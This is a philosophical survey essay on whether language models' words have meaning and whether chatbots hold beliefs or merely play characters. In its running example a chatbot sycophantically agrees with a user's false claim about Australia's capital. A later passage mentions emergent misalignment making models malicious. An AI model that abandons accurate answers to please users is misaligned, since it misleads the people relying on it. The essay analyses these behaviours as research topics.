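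The Starlight example is less convincing than the picture. Robespierre's ally Saint-Just also sat on the Committee of Public Safety and went to the guillotine on the same day, so much of the description fits him too. If a person had written the description, the name would refer to whichever man the writer had in mind. Anyone who says that the name in GPT-4's text refers to Robespierre seems to assume that the model had him in mind, which bibliotechnists deny. With the picture, a reader can at least check which part each name goes with.

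Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that a model's word can inherit its connection to a thing through a chain of use, but points out that the chain doesn't explain how the model uses the word. A model can tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas because it has learned how each name goes with other words.

### Conceptual role

Some philosophers think that a concept gets its meaning from its place in a network of inferences, a view known as conceptual role semantics. Someone who understands "justice", for example, can see that punishing an innocent man is unjust and that a judge who takes bribes is unlikely to deliver justice. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that language models probably capture important aspects of meaning in this sense. They point out, as Millière and Buckner explain, that "justice" and "perpetual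 motion machine" are meaningful although neither has a clear referent in the world. People used these concepts when they wrote the training text, so it contains plenty of evidence about how the concepts are related, and a model could learn those relations from the text alone.

The view works best for logical words. Anyone who knows that "A and B" follows from A together with B, and that A and B each follow from "A and B", knows the whole meaning of "and". Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, accept that learning such relations may be enough for logical words.

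A sceptic can resist the other examples. "Perpetual motion machine" is meaningful because "motion" and "machine" are, much as Harnad's learner could understand "zebra" from "horse" and "stripes". "Justice" is harder to break down this way, although children may learn what is unfair partly from getting the smaller slice of cake. The examples show that a word can have meaning without its own referent, but not that a whole vocabulary could have meaning without any referents.

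Holism is also a problem. If a word's meaning is its role in the whole network, any change to the network threatens to change every meaning in it. Two people with different views about taxation would then mean different things by "justice", and perhaps by "money" and "state" as well, so they couldn't really disagree. A defender can say that meanings only have to be similar, but must then specify how similar and in which respects. The question is pressing for language models because their networks of associations presumably differ from any person's.

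Truth conditions are a bigger difficulty. Knowing what a sentence means involves knowing what the world would have to be like for it to be true, and relations between words don't determine that. In the Twin Earth thought experiment, people on both planets draw the same inferences from "This is water", but the sentence is true of a different liquid on each planet.

The problem can be put mathematically. Suppose a model has learned a set of words W and a relation R between them, such as "is north of". Take any set of objects T with as many members as W, and pair each word w with one object f(w). Now define a relation on the objects by

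R′ = {(f(a), f(b)) : (a, b) ∈ R}.

The objects under R′ now have exactly the same structure as the words under R, whatever the objects are. Three place names that the model has put in order from north to south match three towns, but they also match three teaspoons in a suitable order. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore think that a match in structure can contribute to reference but can't produce it alone. They apply this to findings such as a 2021 study by Liétard and colleagues, in which models' inner states carried information about which countries share a border, and conclude that something further has to make those states about countries.

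Conceptual role could be combined with inherited reference. The chain of use would determine which liquid "water" refers to, and the conceptual role would account for what a speaker grasps about it. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that referring may require some ability to draw inferences, and they expect models to be good at this because models learn connections between words. A defender who accepts this combination can no longer claim that meaning needs no reference, but can still claim that text is enough to learn from.

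Millière and Buckner also question whether models have conceptual roles at all. Inferences can be right or wrong, and it is unclear whether learning to predict words produces inferences or only imitates them with statistical associations, which vary only in strength. They add that Ned Block's 1986 account, which Piantadosi and Hill's argument resembles, included links to perception and action in a concept's role. Text-only models have no such links in any straightforward sense, though models that take in images and operate other software have something closer to them.

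### Function

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask how a language model's inner states could be about anything outside the model, before they ask about its words. They call this the vector grounding problem, a version of Harnad's symbol grounding problem, because a language model works on vectors, which are lists of numbers. They distinguish it from other things called grounding, such as links between words and sensory experience, or the common ground that two speakers build up in conversation. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that they have identified the right problem but thinks it remains unsolved.

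Their answer comes from philosophical theories of how states of a brain can represent things. A state that merely correlates with something doesn't yet represent it, because a representation must be able to be wrong. Suppose a frog has a neural state that flies usually cause and bees sometimes cause. If the state is about whatever causes it, it is about flies or bees, and the frog never makes a mistake. The usual solution is to ask what the state is for. If evolution kept it because it helped frogs to catch flies, its function is to detect flies, and a bee that sets it off has caused an error. Learning can also give a state a function. On this account, an inner state is about something in the world if it meets two conditions:

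1. It carries information about that thing.
2. Evolution or learning selected it because it carries that information.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think text is enough for the first condition. People write about the world after interacting with it, so patterns in their writing carry information about the world, which a model's states can pick up indirectly.

The second condition is harder to meet. Pretraining selects states that help predict the next token, which seems to give them functions concerned only with text. If many people write that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a state that tracks what people tend to write would reduce the loss more than one that tracks which city is the capital. Post-training can change this. If raters check the facts and prefer "Canberra", training favours states that contribute to the correct answer. As Millière and Buckner summarise the argument, fine-tuning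 on human preferences selects states for their contribution to outputs that meet standards such as factual accuracy, and meeting those standards depends on how the world is. A state that then leads the model to answer "Sydney" has failed at its function, even if nobody notices.

It doesn't matter if the state already existed after pretraining. Feathers probably evolved first for warmth, and later selection kept them for flight as well. But raters can reward only what they believe is accurate, so training might select states for tracking what raters will accept, which matches the truth only when the raters are right. Defenders of the account can reply that the frog poses the same difficulty, since its neural state might be for detecting small dark moving things and not flies. Tasks with automatic checks are better in one respect, because whether a program passes its tests doesn't depend on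 what anyone believes, but these tasks cover only part of what models talk about.

Lederman and Mahowald object that base models already produce text that seems meaningful, so post-training can't be what gives a model's words meaning. This is a good objection to an account of what the words mean, but a weaker one to an account of the model's inner states, because the words on a photocopy can refer to things even though nothing inside the photocopier is about anything.

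### Why cameras and bodies may not matter

On the functional account, a model could have states about the world without a camera or a body, as long as its text carries the information and its training selects for it. Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that cameras and bodies wouldn't be enough. They imagine an implant, the "sensorigraph", that records everything a person sees, hears, feels and does. Engineers give it to millions of people at birth and train a neural network on the recordings. Given a few seconds of someone's experience, the network learns to predict the next few so well that nobody can distinguish its output from a real recording.

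Such a network would have extremely rich connections between words, sights and movements, but it would still have learned only to continue recordings of other people's lives, just as a language model learns to continue texts they wrote. If predicting text doesn't give a model's states the function of tracking the world, it is hard to see why predicting recordings would. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the recordings contain far more information about the world than text does, but they regard this as a difference of degree.

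Evolution and learning have both shaped human vision through the consequences of mistakes, such as falling over after misjudging a step. This is one reply to the objection that people also receive only signals, from their eyes and ears. A body is therefore one very effective way of giving inner states the right function, though perhaps not the only one. For a chatbot that takes in photographs, the question on this account would be whether its training rewarded it for getting their contents right.

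### Meaningful output, inner states and understanding

If the argument from inherited reference succeeds, a model's sentences are meaningful, so a model that writes that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete has produced a false statement, not just a string of shapes that resembles one. Mandelkern and Linzen treat whether the model itself refers to Peano as a separate question. In *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, Pepp similarly distinguishes the meaning that words get from a speaker's beliefs and intentions from the meaning they have in the language, whoever uses them. Human speech has both kinds, but on this view a model's output has only the second. Searle could accept all of this, since the notes he passes out of the Chinese room are presumably in meaningful Chinese.

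The functional account would show more about the model, namely that it has states that are about the world and can be mistaken. Coelho Mollo and Millière say they are not claiming that models understand or know anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what the grounding then achieves, and whether models might succeed just as well without it. One answer is that beliefs have to be about something and able to be false. A representationalist who credits a model with a belief about Canberra therefore needs it to have an inner state of this kind, although the state would also have to guide what the model infers and does.

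Only conceptual role bears directly on understanding, because drawing the right inferences with "justice" is a large part of understanding the word. Inference is a smaller part of understanding "cabinet", which also requires the ability to pick out cabinets. A model that takes in only text cannot do this, but researchers can test whether a model that takes in images can.

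## The case that language models have beliefs

A photocopier can produce meaningful sentences without believing them, so anyone who thinks that a language model believes what it writes needs an account of belief that a model could satisfy. Some philosophical accounts of belief require only behaviour that beliefs would explain, while others also require conscious experience or inner states that represent the world.

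An example helps to compare them. A traveller asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia, and it answers "Canberra". She says she wants to see the national parliament, and it plans a trip with a flight to Canberra and a hotel near Parliament House. Then she insists, without evidence, that the capital is Sydney, and the chatbot apologises and agrees.

### Interpretationism

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behaviour. In Daniel Dennett's version, a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires. For example, someone playing against a chess computer can't follow its circuits, but she can predict its next move by assuming that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are. Dennett called this taking the "intentional stance".

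Beliefs and desires come as a package on this view. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, quote a pair of definitions by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, which amount to this:

- Someone desires that P if she tends to do what would bring P about, supposing that her beliefs are true.
- Someone believes that P if she tends to do what would satisfy her desires, supposing that P and her other beliefs are true.

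If a chatbot chooses a flight to Canberra to get a traveller to parliament, its choice is evidence that it believes parliament sits in Canberra, since the flight would serve that goal only if parliament were there. But a chatbot that believed parliament sat in Sydney and wanted her to miss it would choose the same flight. An interpreter can rule this out only by looking at more behaviour, such as whether the chatbot also gives her the right opening hours.

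The view requires little else for something to have beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald point out that it doesn't require consciousness or intelligence, and that it allows very simple creatures to have beliefs. Some people will see that as a reason to reject the view.

### Superficialism and belief*

Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, argues that belief depends only on facts near the surface, which include what a person would do, consciously feel and go on to conclude, but not how the brain produces any of this. On this view, to believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so if asked, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted at the sight of them, and so on. These dispositions hold only if nothing interferes. Someone with this belief may keep quiet when a friend shows off a new pair, or even wear a pair to put off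 a suitor. Schwitzgebel compares belief to extraversion, which is also a matter of how a person tends to act and feel.

Because he counts conscious experience, he thinks that a system with none could at best be an in-between case of a believer. But people will still want to talk about what machines are likely to do, so he defines a substitute, belief*, that leaves experience out. Roughly, a model has the belief* that Canberra is the capital of Australia if:

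- it consistently says so when someone asks;
- it often says so, or writes things that fit, when the fact matters to something else, such as a travel plan;
- it rarely denies it or claims not to know;
- it combines it with its other beliefs*, for example to work out where parliament sits;
- all this stays fairly stable unless new evidence comes up.

In early 2025 Schwitzgebel thought that models didn't generally meet these conditions. He asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, gave iron the wrong atomic number, then listed the elements in the correct order and concluded that the answer was cobalt. Developers have since released much stronger models, so this error is weak evidence about current ones. Even then, he found models very stable on common knowledge, such as the capital of France.

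He expects people to drop the asterisk in practice. Suppose someone moves a patient's pills while a nursing robot is out of the room. The robot returns to the old drawer, finds it empty and asks whether anybody has moved the pills. People will naturally say that it thought they were there, and in time they may stop regarding this as a figure of speech.

### Inner representations and dispositions to act

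A representationalist wants to know what produces the behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein take conditions from existing theories of mind and ask whether models meet them. Nearly every theory, they say, explains belief by some combination of inner representations and dispositions to act. They are fairly confident that models have the representations, and argue that models meet five conditions on them:

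- A model's inner states carry information about the world, which probes can read.
- The states affect what the model writes, as interventions show.
- They work together in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, answered some questions by combining facts that it stored separately.
- Relations between the states mirror relations between things. After examples that paired only reddish colours with their numerical codes, GPT-3 could predict the codes for blues.
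- Training selected the states for what they do, much as evolution selects the states of an animal's brain.

They admit that the evidence is mixed. For example, some models that have learned "A is B" fail to infer "B is A". They also accept that these conditions come in degrees and that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them to a small degree.

The last condition is the most disputed. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that pretraining alone seems to select states only for tracking text. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world may be a means of predicting text, so training would select for that too. A comparison with the heart supports them. Evolution kept hearts because they helped animals leave offspring, but hearts do this by pumping blood, and biologists call that their function. The reply works only where tracking the facts helps prediction, which is less clear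 when many people write the same mistake.

Representationalism requires the traveller's chatbot to have an inner state that represents Canberra as the capital and helps to produce both the answer and the travel plan. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes an early experiment on such states. In 2022 Meng and colleagues altered the language model GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The altered model also advised people to fly to Rome if they wanted to see the tower, so the change affected a related plan. But when given the words "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed that the tower was in Rome would presumably do both, so the edit changed something less general than a human belief.

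Goldstein and Levinstein are much less sure that language models have dispositions to act. They don't think it matters that most models act only by producing text, because a person whose whole life took place in text could still have beliefs and desires. They find better evidence in coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs. A coding agent breaks a task into parts, writes code, tests it and changes its plan when a test fails. The agent's goals and its beliefs about the code are a natural explanation for this behavior.

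But Goldstein and Levinstein see three complications. The user sets the agent's goals, a new session starts without memories of earlier ones, and training may have produced a patchwork of prompt-dependent tendencies rather than a single set of goals. The first two seem to be weak objections to belief. An employee also works towards goals that someone else set, and a man who can no longer form lasting memories can still believe that it is raining. The patchwork is a bigger problem, because an interpreter can't work out beliefs from actions without some idea of what the actions are for. Goldstein and Levinstein find the data inconclusive.

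Goldstein and Levinstein also answer an argument based on the work of the philosopher Grace Helton. Helton holds that a believer ought to give up a belief in the face of strong counter-evidence, and that no one can be obliged to do the impossible. It follows that a state a system can't revise isn't a belief. A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, which seems to rule out belief. They reply that the model's activations still change with what it reads. If Australia moved its capital and the traveller pasted in the news report, the chatbot could use the new capital for the rest of the conversation. It might then have occurrent beliefs, which are active at a particular moment, even if the facts stored in its weights didn't count as beliefs. This is a real concession, because most human beliefs are stored ones, which people keep even when they are asleep.

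Some systems, called language agents, also store their representations as sentences in ordinary language. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that these agents have beliefs and desires by a standard that Jerry Fodor, a leading representationalist, proposed. An agent that writes "parliament is in Canberra" in its notes and consults them before booking a trip has a representation that anyone can read. The paper allows that a psychofunctionalist, who defines belief by the role that scientists find it plays in human minds, might still deny that these agents have beliefs because their internal workings are so different from ours.

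### Generalised attitudes

Chalmers offers a way to study states like belief and desire in language models without first settling whether the models have minds. Philosophers call belief and desire propositional attitudes because each is an attitude to a proposition. A person can believe, hope or merely suppose that it will rain. Chalmers proposes "generalised" propositional attitudes, which play similar roles but don't require a mind. On his account, even a thermostat has them, since it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70.

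His goal is propositional interpretability, which means explaining an AI system by finding its attitudes in its internal workings. The long-term challenge is a "thought log", a running list of what the system judges and wants. For the traveller's chatbot, part of the log might read:

- Goal: the traveller sees parliament.
- Judgement, credence 0.98: parliament is in Canberra.
- Goal: the traveller is satisfied with the conversation.

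Nobody can yet produce such a log reliably. Standard probes test for one proposition at a time, and they need examples that researchers already know to be true or false. Other methods find concepts such as "Australia" and "hot" but don't show whether the model has combined them into "Australia is hot". A reasoning model's written steps are already in sentences, but they may not match how it reached its answer.

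A sceptic could accept all of this, because saying that a model believes things as a thermostat does is a weak claim. Chalmers agrees that whether models have genuine beliefs is a separate question. He thinks several notions are close to "belief" and that arguments over which one deserves the name are partly about words. His proposal is still useful for predicting what the chatbot will book, because the second and third lines of the log could lead it to different bookings.

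### From one answer to a whole mind

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) start from what they say anyone can observe, that ChatGPT understands and answers questions, rather than from a theory of belief. They add that whatever reliably gives correct answers about a topic knows things about it, and whatever knows something believes it. They also hold that answering is an action, that actions come with intentions and intentions with goals, and that anything that can choose actions to reach its goals can reason. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent, although they leave consciousness aside.

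They claim only that answering questions is strong evidence of a mind, not that it is what having a mind consists in. If someone finds Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, he may be innocent, but that mere possibility doesn't weaken the evidence. Similarly, they argue that the Chinese room shows at most that right answers could mislead us about understanding, which everyone already knew.

The argument is weakest in its use of the word "answers". A pocket calculator reliably answers a wide variety of arithmetic questions correctly, but few people would say that it knows or believes anything. Cappelen and Dever could say that a calculator doesn't answer in the full sense. But Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, points out that people converse for reasons, which involve what they want and believe. If answering in the full sense requires such reasons, nobody can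 observe ChatGPT doing so without already assuming that it has beliefs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who deny that models can plausibly have the intentions that meaningful speech requires, could reverse the argument and conclude that models don't really answer questions.

Some people accept that ChatGPT answers questions correctly but deny that it knows the answers. Cappelen and Dever reply that teachers give tests because right answers show what students know, and that if ChatGPT knows nothing, its success looks like a fluke. But a calculator's success isn't a fluke either, and its circuits explain that success without appeal to knowledge. A better reply is that ChatGPT can do far more with a fact than a calculator can. It can restate that Canberra is Australia's capital, draw consequences from that fact and plan a trip around it. This range of abilities supports the view that ChatGPT has beliefs,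 but it is the kind of evidence that interpretationists and dispositionalists use, and it comes from much more than a single answer.

Cappelen and Dever also argue that people correctly judge whether something has a mind well over 99 per cent of the time. But that record dates from a time when only people could hold a long conversation, so it is weak evidence of how well they judge something new that talks as fluently as they do. Cappelen and Dever reply that people also attribute minds to fictional creatures with very different bodies. In fiction, though, the author has already decided that the creature has a mind.

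### Does successful prediction make a belief real?

A critic of interpretationism can object that it may be useful to talk as if a chatbot had a belief about Canberra, but that this doesn't make the belief real. Similarly, saying that water "wants" to run downhill correctly predicts where it will go, even though water has no desires.

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defend a version of interpretationism that tries to meet the objection that the view would attribute wants even to water. In a comment on the pauldfr Substack, Goldstein compares beliefs to tectonic plates, which exist if and only if they are part of the best theory of geology. Likewise, beliefs exist if and only if they are part of the best theory of behaviour, and they needn't be structured representations inside the system. On this view, water has no wants, because gravity explains everything about its behaviour that wants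 would explain, and more.

The blog's author replied that geologists treat plates as causes of earthquakes, not just as a way of summarising them. This is a fair distinction, since plates also leave other traces and satellites can now measure their movement. A belief that showed up only in behaviour would have less support. Schwitzgebel's account suggests one answer, that explanations needn't name a hidden part. A glass can break because it was fragile, even though fragility is just a disposition to break.

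A critic might add that the weights and the input explain everything a model writes, so beliefs are unnecessary. Chalmers accepts that such an explanation may be possible and may often predict better. But no human could follow it, and it would not show what different cases have in common. A chatbot might name Canberra as Australia's capital when answering in French, taking a quiz or planning a trip, through different calculations each time. Saying that it believes Canberra is the capital explains all three answers and predicts what it will do in a new case.

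### Is the behaviour only copied?

Models learned from text written by people who had beliefs, so they may sound like believers without being any. This matters most to anyone who treats behaviour as evidence of something further. Bayes' rule shows why. If E is the observed behaviour, then

odds of belief after E = odds before E × P(E | belief) / P(E | no belief).

A system that only copied common sentences would say "Canberra" nearly as often as a believer would, so the last fraction is close to 1 and the answer is almost no evidence of belief. A coherent new travel plan is harder to produce by copying. If a copier would produce one only a tenth as often as a believer, the plan multiplies the odds of belief by ten.

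The objection is weaker against interpretationists and dispositionalists, who attribute beliefs based on what a system does now, not how it came to do it. Children also learn the names of capitals by repeating what they hear. A child who can only recite "Canberra" in a list hardly believes anything about Australia, but one who can use the fact that Canberra is the capital to find parliament on a map does, even though she learned it the same way.

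Goldstein and Levinstein give evidence that training can take a network beyond copying. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. At first it got the training sums right but did badly on new ones, because it had memorised the answers. After much more training it solved the new sums too, using a general method, and then lost the memorised answers. This shows that a network trained on examples doesn't necessarily just store them, though the network was tiny and had only one task, so the result doesn't show how a chatbot knows about Canberra.

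### Do unstable answers rule out belief?

Goldstein and Levinstein think that instability may be the most serious threat to the claim that models have beliefs. If small changes in wording lead to different answers, the answers don't seem to express a single view. One reply is that each conversation involves a separate agent with its own beliefs, which raises the question of which entity has the beliefs. Separate agents could explain why a model says different things on different days, but not why the traveller's chatbot changed its answer within one conversation.

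They also suggest that a model might have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and might pursue it by saying things it doesn't believe. This fits the chatbot well, and people do the same, as a hotel clerk may when he tells an angry guest that he is right just to end the argument. But hidden goals could explain away any contradiction, so the suggestion needs evidence other than the chatbot's answers.

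The travel plan could provide evidence of what the chatbot believes. Suppose the traveller wins the argument, then tells the chatbot to book whatever she needs to see parliament. If it still books a trip to Canberra, an interpretationist has good reason to say that it never stopped believing Canberra was the capital. If it books a trip to Sydney, it may have changed its mind or may still be humouring her. A representationalist could then check whether the inner state behind the original answer is still there and still affects what the chatbot writes on other subjects.

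Schwitzgebel would care how easily the chatbot gives in. The woman who keeps quiet about her friend's dungarees still thinks they are hideous, and the chatbot could likewise give in once out of politeness and keep its belief*. But if it gives in whenever anyone insists, and then plans accordingly, it fails the stability condition.

Cappelen and Dever warn against concluding that a language model has no mind because it performs poorly. Small children make things up and contradict themselves, yet nobody doubts that they have beliefs. Inconsistency is therefore compatible with having beliefs, though a child who kept switching between calling the same animal a dog and a cat would hardly have a settled belief about that animal.

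Chalmers therefore assesses a model's beliefs subject by subject. If a model consistently gives the same answer, this suggests that it believes that answer, whether the answer is right or wrong. When the answer depends on the prompt, he suggests treating the model as Schwitzgebel treats people who are in between believing and not believing something. For example, a woman whose office has moved may give visitors the new address but drive to the old building whenever she is tired, and there may be no simple answer to where she thinks the office is. A chatbot could be similarly in between about whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, yet firmly believe that Paris is the capital of France.

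## The case that a chatbot plays a character and holds no view of its own

The traveller's chatbot first answered Canberra, then agreed that the answer was Sydney. On one view, neither answer was its own opinion, because it was playing a helpful assistant, and its answers no more revealed a belief than an actor's lines in *Hamlet* reveal what the actor thinks about Denmark. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, has done much to develop this view, starting from an argument about what it takes to know a fact.

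### Knowing which word comes next

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, compares three prompts. A model completes "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", a sentence about where Frodo Baggins returned to with "the Shire", and "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star". A reader sees a fact about the world, a fact about a novel and a line of a rhyme that hardly states anything. The model produces all three in the same way, by predicting which words are likely to follow.

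Shanahan concludes that knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. He supports this with a nursery rhyme, in which a person can know that "little" follows "Twinkle twinkle" even though "twinkle twinkle little" states no fact that anyone could know.

This argument is about the bare network that turns text into probabilities. Shanahan thinks that a whole chatbot is at least the kind of thing that could have beliefs, but that simple question-answering systems had none because they couldn't check what they wrote. By contrast, a person who doubts that Burundi is south of Rwanda can look at a map or ask a geographer, and change her mind.

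Shanahan didn't think post-training made much difference. He imagined a politician, Boris Frump, whom half the public loved and half hated. A base model might complete "Boris Frump is a" with praise or an insult. After training on feedback from raters who preferred neutral answers, it might write "a well-known politician". Shanahan said the model was still predicting words, but now it predicted words that raters would approve of.

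The rhyme shows that predicting a word differs from knowing a fact, but one system can do both. A quiz contestant who completes the sentence about Rwanda produces a likely next word because she knows some geography. Shanahan's argument also requires that nothing inside a model can be sensitive to whether its words are true. That is a claim about trained networks, and inferring it from the training task is what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy.

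The point about checking is also out of date, since chatbots now search the web and run programs. Shanahan had allowed that it would be more compelling to say a system has beliefs if it consulted outside sources, though he still urged caution. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he complains that readers mistook the earlier paper for a reductionist one.

### Twenty questions

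*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) offers a way to talk about chatbots without assuming that they have minds. The software puts a hidden introduction before the user's first message, perhaps describing a conversation with a knowledgeable assistant. The most likely continuation is whatever such an assistant would write, so the model writes the assistant's part. People can then say that the assistant thinks Burundi is south of Rwanda, much as they say that Hamlet thinks Claudius is behind the curtain.

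The paper compares a model to an improviser who hasn't settled who her character is, rather than to an actor who has studied the part. It illustrates this with twenty questions, a game in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. A chatbot that has agreed to think of an object gives answers that fit its earlier ones without having chosen an object, and it names one only when the user gives up.

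The evidence comes from regenerating a chatbot's last reply. Suppose a chatbot is playing a guessing game, and its answers have established that the object is wooden, has strings and goes under the chin. It says the object is a violin, but when the user regenerates the reply, it says viola. A player who had thought of a violin at the start would name it every time. The model instead draws its answer from a probability distribution over several objects that fit the answers so far. Shanahan and colleagues call this a superposition, and they think the model holds a range of possible characters in the same way.

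They tested no people, and nobody can return a human player to the moment before the reveal. People can also play without choosing an object. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which turns the example into a classroom exercise, compares it with a version of the game described by the physicist John Wheeler. In Wheeler's story, the other players had secretly agreed not to choose a word, and each only had to keep the answers consistent. They had no belief about what the word was, because there wasn't one, but they presumably had ordinary beliefs about everything else.

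The game therefore shows that the model isn't committed to an object it never chose. Regenerating replies can also help test the separate question of whether it lacks commitment to facts. If a chatbot names Paris as the capital of France every time the user regenerates the reply, its probabilities favour that answer, whereas they didn't favour the violin in the game. It is also easy to let the model choose an object. A footnote in the paper suggests letting the system record one in a hidden monologue. A reasoning model could do this in its written steps, provided the software keeps those steps in the text that the model reads later.

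Shanahan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a chatbot is "role-play all the way down", with no authentic voice underneath. On their account, it can't make a false statement in good faith. They imagine a model that names France as the World Cup champions because its training ended before Argentina won in 2022. A person with an outdated belief would say the same, but Shanahan and colleagues describe the model as playing a knowledgeable person from the standpoint of 2018.

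It's hard to see what a chatbot could write that would help us tell whether it has beliefs or is only playing a character that does. Berger and Dung (2026), in *Mask or Mind?*, treat this as a general problem for role-play views, because playing an agent with beliefs means behaving much as that agent would. They also report a disagreement about the word "pretend", with some researchers holding that nobody is pretending if there is nothing behind the roles. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, avoids that difficulty by treating conversations with chatbots as make-believe, in which the output has meaning only within the fiction.

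### Which entity would hold the belief?

Chalmers (2025), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users interact with something that has at least quasi-beliefs, states that meet an interpretationist's definition of belief whether or not they are real beliefs. He then asks which entity has them. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, review his candidates and add two of their own. The choice of entity matters for whether beliefs are stable, because the same pair of answers can be one entity contradicting itself on one view and two entities disagreeing on another.

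If the believer is the model that the weights define, a chatbot that tells one user "Canberra" and another "Sydney" has contradicted itself. Chalmers rejects the model as the believer because it is an abstract function that doesn't change as a conversation goes on, and its behaviour varies so much between contexts that no single set of beliefs fits it. A particular machine is also a poor candidate, since a company may process one message of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, and one chip may serve many conversations at once.

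Chalmers prefers to identify the chatbot with a single running conversation and the memory it builds up, even if the company switches to another model halfway through. Beckmann and Butlin think switching models brings in a new mind, because the new model has to read the transcript from the beginning and form its own inner states. On both views, only a change within a conversation, such as the one the traveller caused, can count as instability.

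If researchers ask a chatbot the same question in a hundred fresh conversations and get one answer sixty times and another forty times, they have learned something about the model's weights. But if each conversation is a separate believer, they have polled a hundred believers, and they would have to ask again within each conversation to find out whether any of them had a stable belief.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that anything persists through even a single conversation. He argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also stores activations from earlier tokens and uses them for each prediction. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction made at token 101 uses 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to earlier positions. But they also say that a second server running the same model can rebuild these activations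 almost exactly from the transcript, so Birch could fairly answer that the transcript still provides the connection.

Beckmann and Butlin's own candidates for the mind are based on personas. In one version, a mind is the stretch of a conversation during which a single persona is active. If the assistant gives way to a different character, a new believer has replaced the old one, and nobody has changed their mind. They compare this with Phineas Gage, a railway worker who became impulsive and irreverent after an iron rod went through his frontal lobe. His friends said he was no longer Gage, but the usual view is that he remained the same person. Gage kept his memories, and a new persona likewise has access to everything earlier in the conversation. Beckmann and Butlin admit that this similarity counts against the view.

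In the other version, a persona is a single mind in every conversation where it appears. The helpful assistant would be talking to many people at once, and it could believe contradictory things if two users gave it conflicting but credible news. Beckmann and Butlin find this no stranger than a person believing different things at different times. The comparison isn't perfect, because someone who changes her mind gives up the old belief, while the assistant's separate conversations may never share information.

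### How fixed is the assistant?

A persona can hold beliefs only if it is definite enough for researchers to recognise again. Developers aim to create such a persona. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists implementing an ideal persona for its assistant, Claude, among the team's tasks. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic have proposed a "persona selection model", described by Berger and Dung, in which pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters and post-training makes it favour one, the assistant. The proposal leaves open whether the language model is like an actor who could drop the role or a neutral machine for producing characters.

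In 2025 Chen and colleagues found directions in models' activations that correspond to traits such as malice and sycophancy. They could strengthen a trait by adding to the activations along its direction. In 2026 Lu and colleagues mapped whole characters. Beckmann and Butlin report that Lu's team had three models answer questions in 275 roles and averaged the activations for each role. The roles differed most along a direction running from roles like teacher and librarian to roles like ghost and demon, which Lu's team called the Assistant Axis.

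They then watched a model's position on this axis during a conversation that kept inviting it to dwell on its own experience. It drifted steadily away from the assistant end and began to say that it was conscious. To prevent this, they set a floor τ. If h is the model's activations and v is a direction of length 1 pointing towards the assistant end, they replaced h with

h + max(0, τ − h·v) v,

which changes nothing until the model drifts below the floor and then pushes it back. With the floor in place, the claims of consciousness disappeared.

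In a related intervention on Qwen 3 32B, Beckmann and Butlin altered only the stored activations from the model's own earlier replies and left the text of the conversation unchanged. When they asked "who are you?" ten times without the change, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, but with the change it always called itself a language model. The assistant is therefore a recognisable state that tends to persist, though a user's messages can move a model out of it. The evidence comes from a few open-weight models, and Beckmann and Butlin call their own experiment preliminary.

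Further training can also displace the assistant character. In "emergent misalignment", developers train a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, and it becomes malicious on unrelated subjects. By contrast, Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This weakens the case for crediting the assistant with beliefs of its own. If a trait appears in ordinary chats but not when the same model is working through a coding task, it looks more like a role played on particular occasions than a settled character.

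### People play roles too

Defenders of the role-play view can compare a chatbot to a barrister who argues for a client she privately thinks is guilty, while adding that the chatbot has no private opinion. But people can grow into their roles. A new teacher may start by imitating a confident teacher and, ten years later, no longer be imitating anyone. Chalmers similarly distinguishes a model that merely plays a role from one that has realised it.

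Some roles clearly change only a model's answers. In a 2025 Anthropic research note, Kauvar told Claude 3.5 Haiku that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. The model replied that it didn't know and asked to play with blocks.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether models take on the beliefs of characters they play. They had models play historical figures, including Darwin, and collected claims that the character would have accepted but that are now known to be false, such as that light waves travel through an invisible aether. A probe scored each claim from 0 (typical of false statements) to 1 (typical of true ones). In a separate test, they inserted a false claim as if the model had written it, objected that many experts disagreed, and recorded whether the model stood by it. They also asked questions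 whose answers depended on the claim.

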